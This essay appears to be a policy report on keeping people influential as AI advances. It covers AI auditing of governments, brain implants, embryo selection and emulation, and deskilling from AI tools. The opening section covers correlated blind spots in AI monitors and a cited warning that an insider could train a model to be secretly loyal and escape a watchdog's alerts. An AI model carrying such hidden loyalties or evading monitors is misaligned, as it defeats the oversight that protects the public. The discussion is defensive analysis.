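The best models come from a few companies, so a watchdog may well use the same model as the organisation it checks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens (credit for using its models), which METR mostly spent on data analysis, so METR was studying Anthropic partly with Anthropic's own AI. There is no sign that this distorted METR's findings, but such dependence could matter more when AI does most of the auditing.

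Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 unlawful decisions. Its own AI check misses 10 percent of them, and so does the auditors' AI. If the two make unrelated mistakes, about 10 decisions get past both. If both run on the same model and miss the same cases, all 100 get past. The auditors may not notice these missed decisions, because a second check that agrees with the first makes the result look more convincing.

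The overlap could also be deliberate. Forethought warns that someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. A watchdog that used this model might never receive an alert about that person.

A second model from a different developer would help, though models trained on similar data may share some weaknesses. Auditors could also plant violations and count how many their AI finds. People could then read a small random sample of what the AI passed as lawful.

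### Checking a government that uses AI

The tool that finds 200 wrongly stopped payments could also have drawn up the list of 200 critics. Forethought expects cheap data processing to make it possible to prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented scale. Even a system built to check officials could be used for this, because a benefits office's records contain so much private information about the people it serves. The design in which nobody can see the full set of records would reduce this danger, but a government that controlled the system might be able to remove that protection.

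It therefore matters whose behaviour the system records and who receives its alerts. Forethought wants governments to log all their use of AI and treat the logs as official records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an outside body, such as a court or legislative committee, rather than to the agency that gave the order. Forethought also wants whistleblowers in secret services to be able to talk to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security.

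Logs reveal an unlawful order only after someone has given it, and they can't replace the official who would have refused. To help fill that gap, Forethought suggests training government AI to follow the law rather than just instructions, and requiring several people to authorise the most dangerous actions, though human approval can become a formality. *AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. A law-following system would have to identify which laws apply and whose interpretation counts, and disputes between a president and a court are often about these questions.

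A leader could also abolish many of these safeguards before abusing the power they restrain. Forethought accepts this, but thinks some would be hard for one person to remove, and that leaders may be less tempted when there is no clear opportunity. Groups outside the state can make removal more visible. Forethought proposes a public tracker of AI contracts, emergency declarations and secrecy decisions, backed by regular freedom-of-information requests. The tracker would work poorly for military and intelligence agencies, where the danger may be greatest, because most of the relevant documents are secret. Legislatures have more leverage over these agencies. The US Congress passes defence and intelligence bills every year, and could use one to make the logs compulsory while the agencies still rely mainly on people.

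## Can human augmentation keep people relevant beside advanced AI?

Delegates, bargaining tools and AI auditors leave people themselves as they are, whereas human augmentation would change their brains or bodies.

Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, has argued for years that people must merge with machines or risk becoming irrelevant. He sees bandwidth as the main problem, because people type and speak far more slowly than computers exchange data. According to Vance's *The Merge*, Silicon Valley uses this term for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs to link brains with computers, and the company raised $252 million in January 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026), investors expect AI to become so advanced that people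 will be willing, and "perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

Early proposals to amplify human intellect relied on computers and training rather than surgery. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he spent about 85 percent of his thinking time on preparation, such as plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this work while people set goals and judged results. Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory later invented the computer mouse, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that engineers should improve people's tools, methods and training together. Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines might solve important military problems alone by 1980. He wrote that this left about 15 years to use the partnership, though it could be 10 or 500.

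Augmentation could restore abilities that people have lost, help them compete with AI at work, and help them understand and oversee it. Almost all the good evidence so far concerns restoring lost abilities.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records brain activity, and software translates it into words or commands. One of the best results comes from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words.

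*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that a man used a brain–computer interface at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced almost two million words with it, at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. When he copied sentences from a screen, the newest software got over 99 percent of the words right. But in everyday use, he rated only 53 percent of sentences as completely correct straight away. He corrected another 13 percent himself and rated 26 percent as mostly correct. Carers spend about 20 minutes a day connecting the equipment, which plugs into wires that pass through his skin.

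Other systems are faster but less accurate or more limited. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, lists one that reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words but got about a quarter of the words wrong. Another reached 91 words a minute with 50 set phrases, but only 48 words a minute with the larger vocabulary, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). Most of these studies had a single participant. People without a disability speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so for a healthy person these systems, which require brain surgery, would currently be slower than speaking.

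Neuralink's implant is wireless, and a robot inserts its flexible threads into the brain. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays the company's figures from January, when it had 21 participants. Several controlled a cursor faster than the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of mouse users, and some typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute in a separate speech trial.

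By late November Neuralink had more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it begin a pivotal trial called LINK. Results from a pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has not announced how many people will take part or when the trial will end.

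China already allows sales of NEO, a brain implant from the company Neuracle that it approved in March 2026. NEO helps people with spinal injuries move their hands with a special glove. *Brain-computer interfaces in China* (Kovalev, 2026) explains that the implant has only eight contacts, which sit above the brain's outer membrane. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* reports that surgeons had completed 14 commercial implantations by 5 December. A year after surgery, 81 percent of trial participants had significantly better use of their arms, even without external assistive devices.

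Neuralink's rivals show how much engineering remains. Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a vein in the neck. It paused enrolment in its current trial on 12 November because of a problem with the lead connecting the electrodes to the electronics. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) adds that only ten people had received the first version in Synchron's two earlier trials. Another rival, Paradromics, advertises more than 200 bits per second in its *Clinical Study*, but this hardware benchmark does not show how fast a patient could communicate.

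Devices outside the skull avoid surgery but pick up a much weaker signal. Meta's Brain2Qwerty tries to reconstruct sentences that healthy volunteers type from memory. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports that the first version got 32 percent of characters wrong with magnetic brain scans and 67 percent wrong with electrodes on the scalp. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that the published version reduced the error with magnetic scans to 29 percent. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery* reports up to 78 percent accuracy for a second version. But magnetic scanners are bulky and usually need a shielded room, and the volunteers could already type much more accurately with their fingers.

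Healthy adults will probably have to wait years for a useful implant, because the trials enrol people with severe disabilities, who have far more to gain from a risky operation. Implants have also become faster only gradually. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that the best participant in a 2017 study controlled a computer at 3.7 bits per second. Neuralink's figure of just over 10 is less than three times that, though the two tests may differ. In 2024 Musk predicted that the company would exceed the record by orders of magnitude in the coming years.

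### Why bandwidth is not enough

Even a perfect brain implant can only transmit what its user has already thought. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about 10 bits per second. They expect that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about the same rate, however many electrodes his implant had.

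Suppose an engineer spends an hour checking an AI system's plan for a power station: 30 minutes reading, 25 thinking and 5 typing the decision. An implant that made typing instantaneous would save five minutes, or about 8 percent of the time. A device that put text directly into the brain might save more, but the engineer would still have to understand the plan, and today's communication implants carry information out of the brain, not into it.

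The engineer's judgement also has to improve the result. Suppose AI gets 95 of every 100 decisions right, and the engineer reviews them, correcting two of the five mistakes but overruling three correct decisions. The pair then gets 94 right, and an employer would do better without the engineer. A faster connection would let the engineer make the same changes sooner, but the pair would still get only 94 right.

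For some years after computers beat the world chess champion, a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone. As the programs improved, people had less and less to add. A player with an implant would have the same difficulty, because the player's moves would still be worse than the computer's.

Defenders of merging could reply that a mature interface would do more than pass messages, and might let people draw on a machine's memory or calculations as easily as on their own. That would extend human thought, but researchers do not yet know how to build such an interface. If the machine supplied most of the reasoning, the human contribution might still matter to the person, who would experience the results as their own, but add little that an employer or government needed. Complementary AI gives people leverage only while the work would be worse without them, and this is also true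 of AI connected through a surgical implant.

### Drugs and stimulation

Stimulants such as methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, increase the activity of brain chemicals involved in attention. Adults could start using them within hours, but their effects on healthy people are small. A 2020 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues found that methylphenidate improved performance on mental tests by 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, by 0.12. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these gains would equal about 3 and 2 points. But the tests measured abilities such as memory and attention, so the drugs may not raise intelligence itself.

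People may also work harder on stimulants without working better. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults a drug or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Those on a drug spent more time and tried more moves, but the quality of their effort fell. Anyone overseeing AI would need good judgement more than persistence.

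Electrical stimulation usually sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp to make neurons more or less likely to fire. A 2015 review by Horvath and colleagues found no reliable effect of a single session on healthy people's thinking. Later studies of repeated sessions have been more encouraging, particularly for memory in older people. Stimulation could one day help tired or ageing overseers, but nothing suggests it could help them keep up with AI.

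### Selecting and editing embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

The possible gain depends on three things. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the score explains 10 percent of the variance in IQ, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points, in the whole population. But the embryos are siblings, and only about half of the genetic variance lies between siblings, which reduces the standard deviation to 3.4 points. The expected gain is therefore:

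15 × 1.54 × √(0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 5.2 IQ points

Better scores help more than extra embryos, as the same calculation shows for other cases:

| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 10% of variance | Score explains 20% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 8.4 points | 11.9 points | 18.8 points |

The last column matches the estimates in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which assumed far better predictions than were available then. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) put the realistic gain at about 2.5 points. In 2024 the Guardian reported that the start-up Heliospect Genomics was promising more than six points from ten embryos. By the formula above, this would require a score that explains about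 14 percent of the variance.

If each embryo has a 50 percent chance of leading to a birth, parents often end up with their second or third choice, and the expected gain drops from the ideal 5.2 points to 3.8. Scores for mental traits also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because they pick up the effects of growing up in a more educated family. If the score works only 60 percent as well between siblings, the gain falls further to about 2.3 points, close to the estimate by Karavani and colleagues.

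Shulman and Bostrom also considered a more powerful method, iterated selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them, and select again, completing several generations in a laboratory within a few years. They thought five rounds might add as much as 65 points, though with diminishing returns and much uncertainty. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made out of stem cells, but nobody has shown that repeated rounds would produce healthy people.

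Editing would change an embryo's variants directly, so a child could have variants that neither parent carries. But most variants have tiny effects. If each useful edit added 0.1 points, matching the ideal gain from selection would take about 50 edits. If each edit had a 1 percent chance of a harmful error, an embryo with 50 edits would have a 39 percent chance of at least one. Scientists would also need to know which variants cause a difference, whereas the scores used for selection can rely on variants that are merely located near the causal ones.

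A child from an embryo that parents choose in 2027 will start work in the late 2040s.

### Emulated brains

Brain emulation would copy a person's mind into software. Scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to record its neurons and connections, work out how each part behaves, and simulate the whole brain. If it worked, the copy would think like the original but could run faster or in many places at once.

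Whole brain emulation is the only route that could in principle let people work as fast as AI, and it has the strongest case for use in oversight. An emulated auditor running a thousand times faster than a person could do almost three years of work in a day. But the science is at an early stage. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simulation based on it correctly predicted which neurons trigger feeding. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of the chemistry through which experience changes them. Nobody can give a reliable date for human emulation.

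The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulated people would themselves displace ordinary ones. Suppose running a copy of an excellent lawyer costs 2 dollars an hour. Making more copies is profitable as long as lawyers earn more than that, so competition drives the wage down towards 2 dollars. Ordinary lawyers cannot live on this and have to leave the profession. The same happens in every job emulations can do. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, while everyone else retires on their property or investments. People without any would depend on others' generosity.

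Ordinary people would lose collective influence to the emulations just as they would to AI, although one could still count the outcome as a success for humanity because the emulations would have human memories and values. The emulations might not have much influence either, since whoever owned their hardware could pause them, delete them or replace them with more obedient copies.

### Can augmentation arrive in time?

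METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a task as within reach if a model succeeds half the time. The best public models can complete 27-hour tasks. If the trend continued, that figure would pass 150 hours before a baby from an embryo chosen today was born. Nobody can sensibly extend the trend over the twenty years until that child starts work, and hours of software work don't convert into IQ points. But the difference in pace is so large that a more exact comparison would hardly change the conclusion that embryo selection is too slow to help people compete with AI at work.

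Defenders reply that AI could speed up the biology. It already helps to decode brain signals, and the ALS patient's accuracy rose when researchers switched to a newer kind of neural network. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. This would help most with implants and emulation, whose main obstacles are technical, and least with embryos, because children would still take two decades to grow up. Safety studies also need time to reveal slow damage, though better models of the brain might shorten them. AI that could achieve all this would already have taken over much of the research that enhanced people might hope to do.

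A slowdown in AI development would give augmentation more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international halt to advanced AI, hopes that people with enhanced intelligence could then work out how to build it safely. A pause of five or ten years might be long enough to develop better implants. Embryo selection would need more than twenty years, so governments would have to keep an agreement for a generation.

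The best reply is that modest gains could matter if they reached the people who oversee AI, because a small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high IQs. About 135 people in 100,000 have an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 5 points, that number would rise to about 380, and the additional people might find flaws in AI systems that would otherwise go unnoticed. But if only 2 percent of parents used selection, the number would rise only to 140.

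Drugs and implants could instead go to the small number of people who check AI, but these people are often limited by something other than intelligence. The six METR evaluators at Anthropic, for example, needed access to evidence and permission to publish it, which an implant would not have given them. Funding more evaluators or better AI tools would probably improve oversight sooner than trying to enhance the existing evaluators.

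### Safety and consent

Implants can cause infections and bleeding. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that studies are small and sometimes share participants, that long-term monitoring is incomplete, and that no type of implant has been established as generally safe. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026) offers some reassurance about durability. In this study of 14 people, most arrays could still detect intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. But a healthy 25-year-old who wanted an implant for work would need it to last for decades, or face repeated operations.

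A patient may reasonably accept these risks. Noland Arbaugh, who received Neuralink's first human implant in 2024, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years and could use a computer only with a stick in his mouth. He told Vance that his main worry was how his mother would feel if something went wrong. In UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, the trial's lead surgeon in London calls the ability to navigate technology "a vital aspect of personal agency". For people like Arbaugh, implants strengthen agency whether or not they help anyone compete with AI.

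Embryos can't consent. Parents make many decisions for their children, including where they grow up and go to school, but a harmful genetic edit could also pass to grandchildren. Embryo selection is less risky because it chooses among embryos that could have existed anyway. But variants that raise one trait can affect others, so parents who select for IQ might unknowingly select for a disorder too.

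### Pressure and unequal access

An enhancement that only some people can afford could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Heliospect was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. A small enhanced elite might oversee AI better than today's officials do, but the public would have no more influence over that elite than it has over officials now. Public health systems could pay for enhancements, as many already do for fertility treatment, but they would have to justify the expense when sick people also need the money.

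Wide access brings a different danger, which is that people may feel forced to get implants to compete for work. Suppose 100 people compete for ten jobs, and an implant would improve everyone's work equally. If all 100 get one, the employer gets better workers, but each person's chance of a job is the same as before. If 1 percent of operations go badly wrong, one person will be seriously harmed. Yet anyone who refused the implant would risk losing out to those who had one. A law against requiring or rewarding implants at work could reduce this pressure, much as sports authorities ban drugs that athletes would otherwise feel forced to take. Such a ban would be hard to keep if other countries allowed implants and prospered, or if AI threatened to take all ten jobs.

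### Who controls the implant

A person who relies on an implant also relies on the company that maintains it. More than 350 people had received artificial retinas from the American company Second Sight when it stopped supporting the devices and nearly went bankrupt. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that some users had lost their restored sight because the equipment failed and nobody would repair it. Tu's list of harms in published studies also includes the loss of functions that users have come to depend on. A worker whose job required an implant would have even less power to bargain with its maker over prices and terms than a customer has with a phone company.

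The maker may also influence what its users say. The ALS patient's system uses a language model to guess words, and he can see and correct the result. If a commercial decoder worked faster than its user could check, a bias towards certain phrases or products might be hard to notice. Such a decoder would raise the problem of the disloyal delegate, and it would also have access to signals that people cannot choose to stop producing.

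Some protections already exist. The patient can switch on a privacy mode that stops the system from saving his data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and its Supreme Court later ordered the company Emotiv to delete data it had collected from a former senator's headset. Regulators could also require makers to set aside money for repairs and removal, and to let other companies maintain an implant if its maker fails. They could let users run the decoding software on their own devices, so that no company could remotely alter or switch off their speech.

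## How do tools that help people come to replace or weaken them?

AI that helps someone with a task can end up replacing them, or leave them unable to do the task alone, without anybody planning it. For example, a council might buy software that reads applications for disabled parking permits and recommends a decision on each. At first the officers who decide on permits still read every application and treat the recommendation as a second opinion. But the software is nearly always right and they have a backlog, so they start reading only the applications that look unusual. A few years later, the experienced officers are out of practice and the newer ones have never assessed an application from scratch. They still sign every decision, but only as a formality. Eventually the council sees no reason to keep paying officers to sign, and lets the software make the decisions.

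Officers check less because it is convenient, but much of what happens next is due to cost. If a full check takes 15 minutes and the software gets 2 applications in 100 wrong, the council pays for 12.5 hours of work for every mistake its officers catch. If a new version gets only 2 in 1,000 wrong, that rises to 125 hours. Checking therefore gets harder to justify as the software improves, even if the remaining mistakes are serious. Competition makes it harder still, because a contractor that has already dropped the checks can offer to run the service for less. The software company has little reason to object, since a council without trained officers will find it hard to cancel the contract.

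This sequence can stop at any point, and some steps have stronger evidence than others. Experiments show clearly that people accept wrong answers from AI. Results on whether people lose skills are mixed, and there seems to be little systematic research on how human approval becomes a formality or when organisations then remove the person.

### Why people stop checking

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Two-thirds of the people could ask a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly set up to give a wrong answer with a confident explanation about half the time. These people asked it about just over half the puzzles, and when it was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time.

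People without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71 percent when it was set to give the right answer and 32 percent when it was set to give a wrong one. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, but wrong advice still made them less accurate.

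The same figures suggest that relying on AI is often sensible. People with this chatbot would have done better on average than people without it as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. An officer who rarely checks software that is right 98 percent of the time is acting reasonably, but will probably miss most of its errors, including some that would have been obvious to someone reading the file.

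Better tools can lead people to supervise them less carefully. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

An approval is a formality when the person who gives it has no realistic chance to refuse. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off on rejecting more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software much simpler than today's AI had flagged the claims. Cigna disputed the report.

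Records from this stage are also misleading. Officers might approve 99.9 percent of recommendations because the software hardly ever makes mistakes, or because they have stopped reading the files. A manager may assume the first explanation and conclude that the officers are unnecessary.

### What happened in chess

Chess is the usual example of a partnership between people and machines that worked for a while. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first event where both players could consult a computer. From 2005 to 2008, online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of players and programs, and two American amateurs won the first one. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), teams of people and machines, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best players and the best programs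 in these tournaments.

Their advantage is hard to measure. One method is to have a strong chess program grade every move, but the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* points out that in one study, many of the teams had used earlier versions of the grading program, which could have biased the results.

The centaurs' advantage probably lasted about a decade after the first freestyle tournament. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see much benefit in adding a person. In 2017 a program playing alone won a freestyle event in which the best centaur came third, although Kasparov said that year that a program with a good operator could still beat the best computers. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) summarises Kasparov's account, in which people first handled strategy while computers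 handled tactics, but increasingly did "quality control" as the programs improved.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that the human contribution can shift to a different task. For example, a player might stop choosing moves and instead choose which of several programs to trust. Shoresh's simulations support this only in part. He paired a program that imitates human players with a superhuman one, and found that the pair could in principle play better than either alone if something chose well between their moves. But a neural network with no chess expertise learned to choose better than a chess expert did. Human-style play may therefore still be useful even if no human is needed to provide it.

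Chess also shows that machines can replace people at a task without weakening them. Gaessler and Piezunka, cited by Yao, found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computers served as opponents, and players still had to learn to win on their own because tournaments ban computer help.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relays a prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful partnership between a person and a machine will last more than ten years. A commenter replied that games with fixed options and no hidden information are a poor guide to other human work. This is a good objection. A chess program can improve by playing itself millions of times, because the rules determine who won. A decision about a parking permit is harder to score, and the officer making it may know something that isn't in the file.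 Partnerships may therefore last longer in such work.

But without a clear score, people could also lose their jobs sooner. In chess, people could tell from the results when the human partner had stopped helping. A council has no comparable results, so it might remove officers who still catch important mistakes, just because the software is cheaper.

### Performance with AI, without it, and later

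AI can improve people's performance while they use it and worsen it after they lose access to it. Few studies have measured whether people are still worse off months later.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students. It took place at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute maths sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Students with an ordinary chatbot got 48 percent better grades than students without AI on practice problems, but 17 percent worse grades when they had to work alone. Another group had a version that gave hints and was designed to protect learning. Their practice grades were 127 percent better, and most of the later harm disappeared. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their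 learning, so students may not notice this kind of harm.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found a similar effect in working programmers. It asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and half could use an AI assistant. Anthropic reports that this half averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they supervise AI. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

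Even ten minutes of help from AI can make people perform worse just after they lose it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems and removed the AI assistant without warning before the last three. In the larger and better controlled of two such experiments, people who had been given the assistant solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who never had it. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the assistant, so part of the gap between these two groups may reflect existing differences between them. Frustration at suddenly losing help may also have lowered scores, and the effect might fade within a day.

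Most of these people failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one they had. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as the decline of a competence that someone already had. The best-known evidence for it is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before AI became routine there with those they performed without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4 percent of 648 after it. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

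A Norwegian trial found no decline in doctors' ability to find polyps without AI after a period of using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of procedures before they had AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Adjusting for differences between patients and other factors removed almost all of the gap between the before and after rates. Experienced doctors stayed at 27 to 28 percent throughout.

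The trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. But its estimate for experienced doctors makes a decline as large as the one in Poland unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths. The Polish doctors were probably still using AI with other patients and may have got used to waiting for its signal, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If this explains the difference, the Polish study measured a habit that doctors can unlearn rather than a lasting loss of skill.

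People can even learn from using AI for longer. Yao describes a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, which Yao also summarises, senior patent lawyers who had used AI went on to do better without it than a control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, apparently because some had learned from the AI while others had relied on it to do the work.

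Help from AI may also reduce what people learn from one another. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) found in 12 of 13 interviews with software developers that juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI answered such questions. The seniors may be glad of the time, but they lose a chance to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

None of this shows that AI is already eroding skills across society. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that such erosion would be hard to detect because data on how people use AI mostly record the skills they already have, and the experiments that measure learning are too small to represent everyone.

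### Which losses matter for influence

Useful tools make some skills obsolete, and usually nobody minds. Few engineers today can use a slide rule, but engineers have no less influence than they did before. If AI finds more tumours than doctors did, patients may be better off with doctors who depend on it. Yao accepts that losing a routine skill looks harmless while AI is reliable and always available, but the loss becomes a problem when AI fails or is unavailable.

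A calculator also differs from AI in who controls it. The calculator's maker can't change its answers after selling it, and a replacement costs a few dollars. A company that runs an AI system can change its behaviour overnight, raise its price or withdraw it. People's influence therefore depends less on how many skills they lose than on whether they can still judge the results, refuse them, change provider and go back to doing the work themselves.

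People can often judge a result without being able to produce it, as patients do when they try a hearing aid. But somebody has to find the less obvious faults, and the programmers who learned with AI were worst at this. Refusing an order may need less skill but more authority and information. An official doesn't need technical knowledge to object to an order that cuts off the government's critics, but one who signs a thousand decisions at a time would never see whom they affect.

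An organisation has bargaining power over its provider if it can switch to another one or take the work back. Suppose a council pays 100,000 dollars a year for its software and could do the work with its own officers for 150,000. The provider would lose the contract if it charged more than 150,000. Once the officers have gone, hiring and training new ones would make the first year cost 400,000 dollars, so the provider can charge much more. A rival that charges 100,000 dollars would hold the price down, but only if the council can move its records cheaply. If the move costs 30,000 dollars, the present provider can charge up to 130,000 in the first year before the council would save money by leaving.

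Not everyone needs to keep all these abilities. A country could probably manage with a few hundred people who can assess permits by hand and train others as a backup, like a hospital's generators. But it needs many more people who can refuse an order, because a ruler could replace or intimidate a few hundred.

### What providers gain from dependence

A company that charges $20 a month earns $120 from a learner who can manage alone after six months, and $1,200 from one who still needs help after five years. The company may encourage dependence without planning to, simply by keeping whichever version of its product people use most. User ratings can have a similar effect. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues in which users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

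Providers also have reasons to teach their users. Schools and employers may pay more for a product that improves people's own abilities, and skilled users may find more uses for AI. In July, Anthropic released a feature that shows Claude users what they have used AI for and how it shaped what they did. But such features are optional, and the people who rely on AI most may be the least likely to use them.

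### Which remedies have worked

The best-tested remedy is AI that teaches or asks questions instead of giving answers, as in the Turkish school. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor barred from giving answers could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning, though longer studies are needed. Learning need not take much longer. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, seven people who asked the AI only about concepts finished in about 22 minutes and scored 65 percent on the quiz, while four who let it write everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach.

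However, people often prefer tools that give answers over tools that teach. In the experiment with fractions, 61 percent of participants with AI said they used it mainly to get answers. Tools that teach will therefore work best where someone other than the user, such as a school, chooses the tool.

The evidence for practising without AI is weaker. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. Each standard deviation increase in those signs was associated with a reduction in improvement of about 6 percent of the average gain. Users who had reached contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person showed no significant slowdown. Yao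 suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise rather than to avoid practice. But those who qualify may also differ in other ways.

A ban on using AI needs supervision to work. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another trial, with stricter warnings, 25 percent still did.

Some proposals would make people think before they approve a decision. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes two from Michael Schrage, a researcher there. A charter would set out what an AI agent may decide alone, and an "escrow" would hold important decisions, with the reasoning behind them, until someone had reviewed them. These ideas are theoretical, though the institute also mentions research by Renee Gosline that found well-placed friction improves results with little loss of efficiency.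 Employers could also test whether reviewers are paying attention, as airports already do with X-ray software that adds images of weapons to scans of real bags.

Komissarov proposes preparing people for AI failures by letting them experience some in a safe setting, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Short videos based on this idea have helped people recognise manipulation online, but Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested the approach against misleading AI.

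A staged handover would keep people in practice while the software takes over. The council could have its officers decide a random 5 percent of applications without seeing the software's recommendation. With 20,000 applications a year, this would take about 250 hours, or seven weeks of one officer's time. The council would also learn how often the software and its officers disagree, which it can't learn from officers who have already seen the recommendation. It could hand over each new type of case only after the software had done well on it, and take it back if the software got worse.

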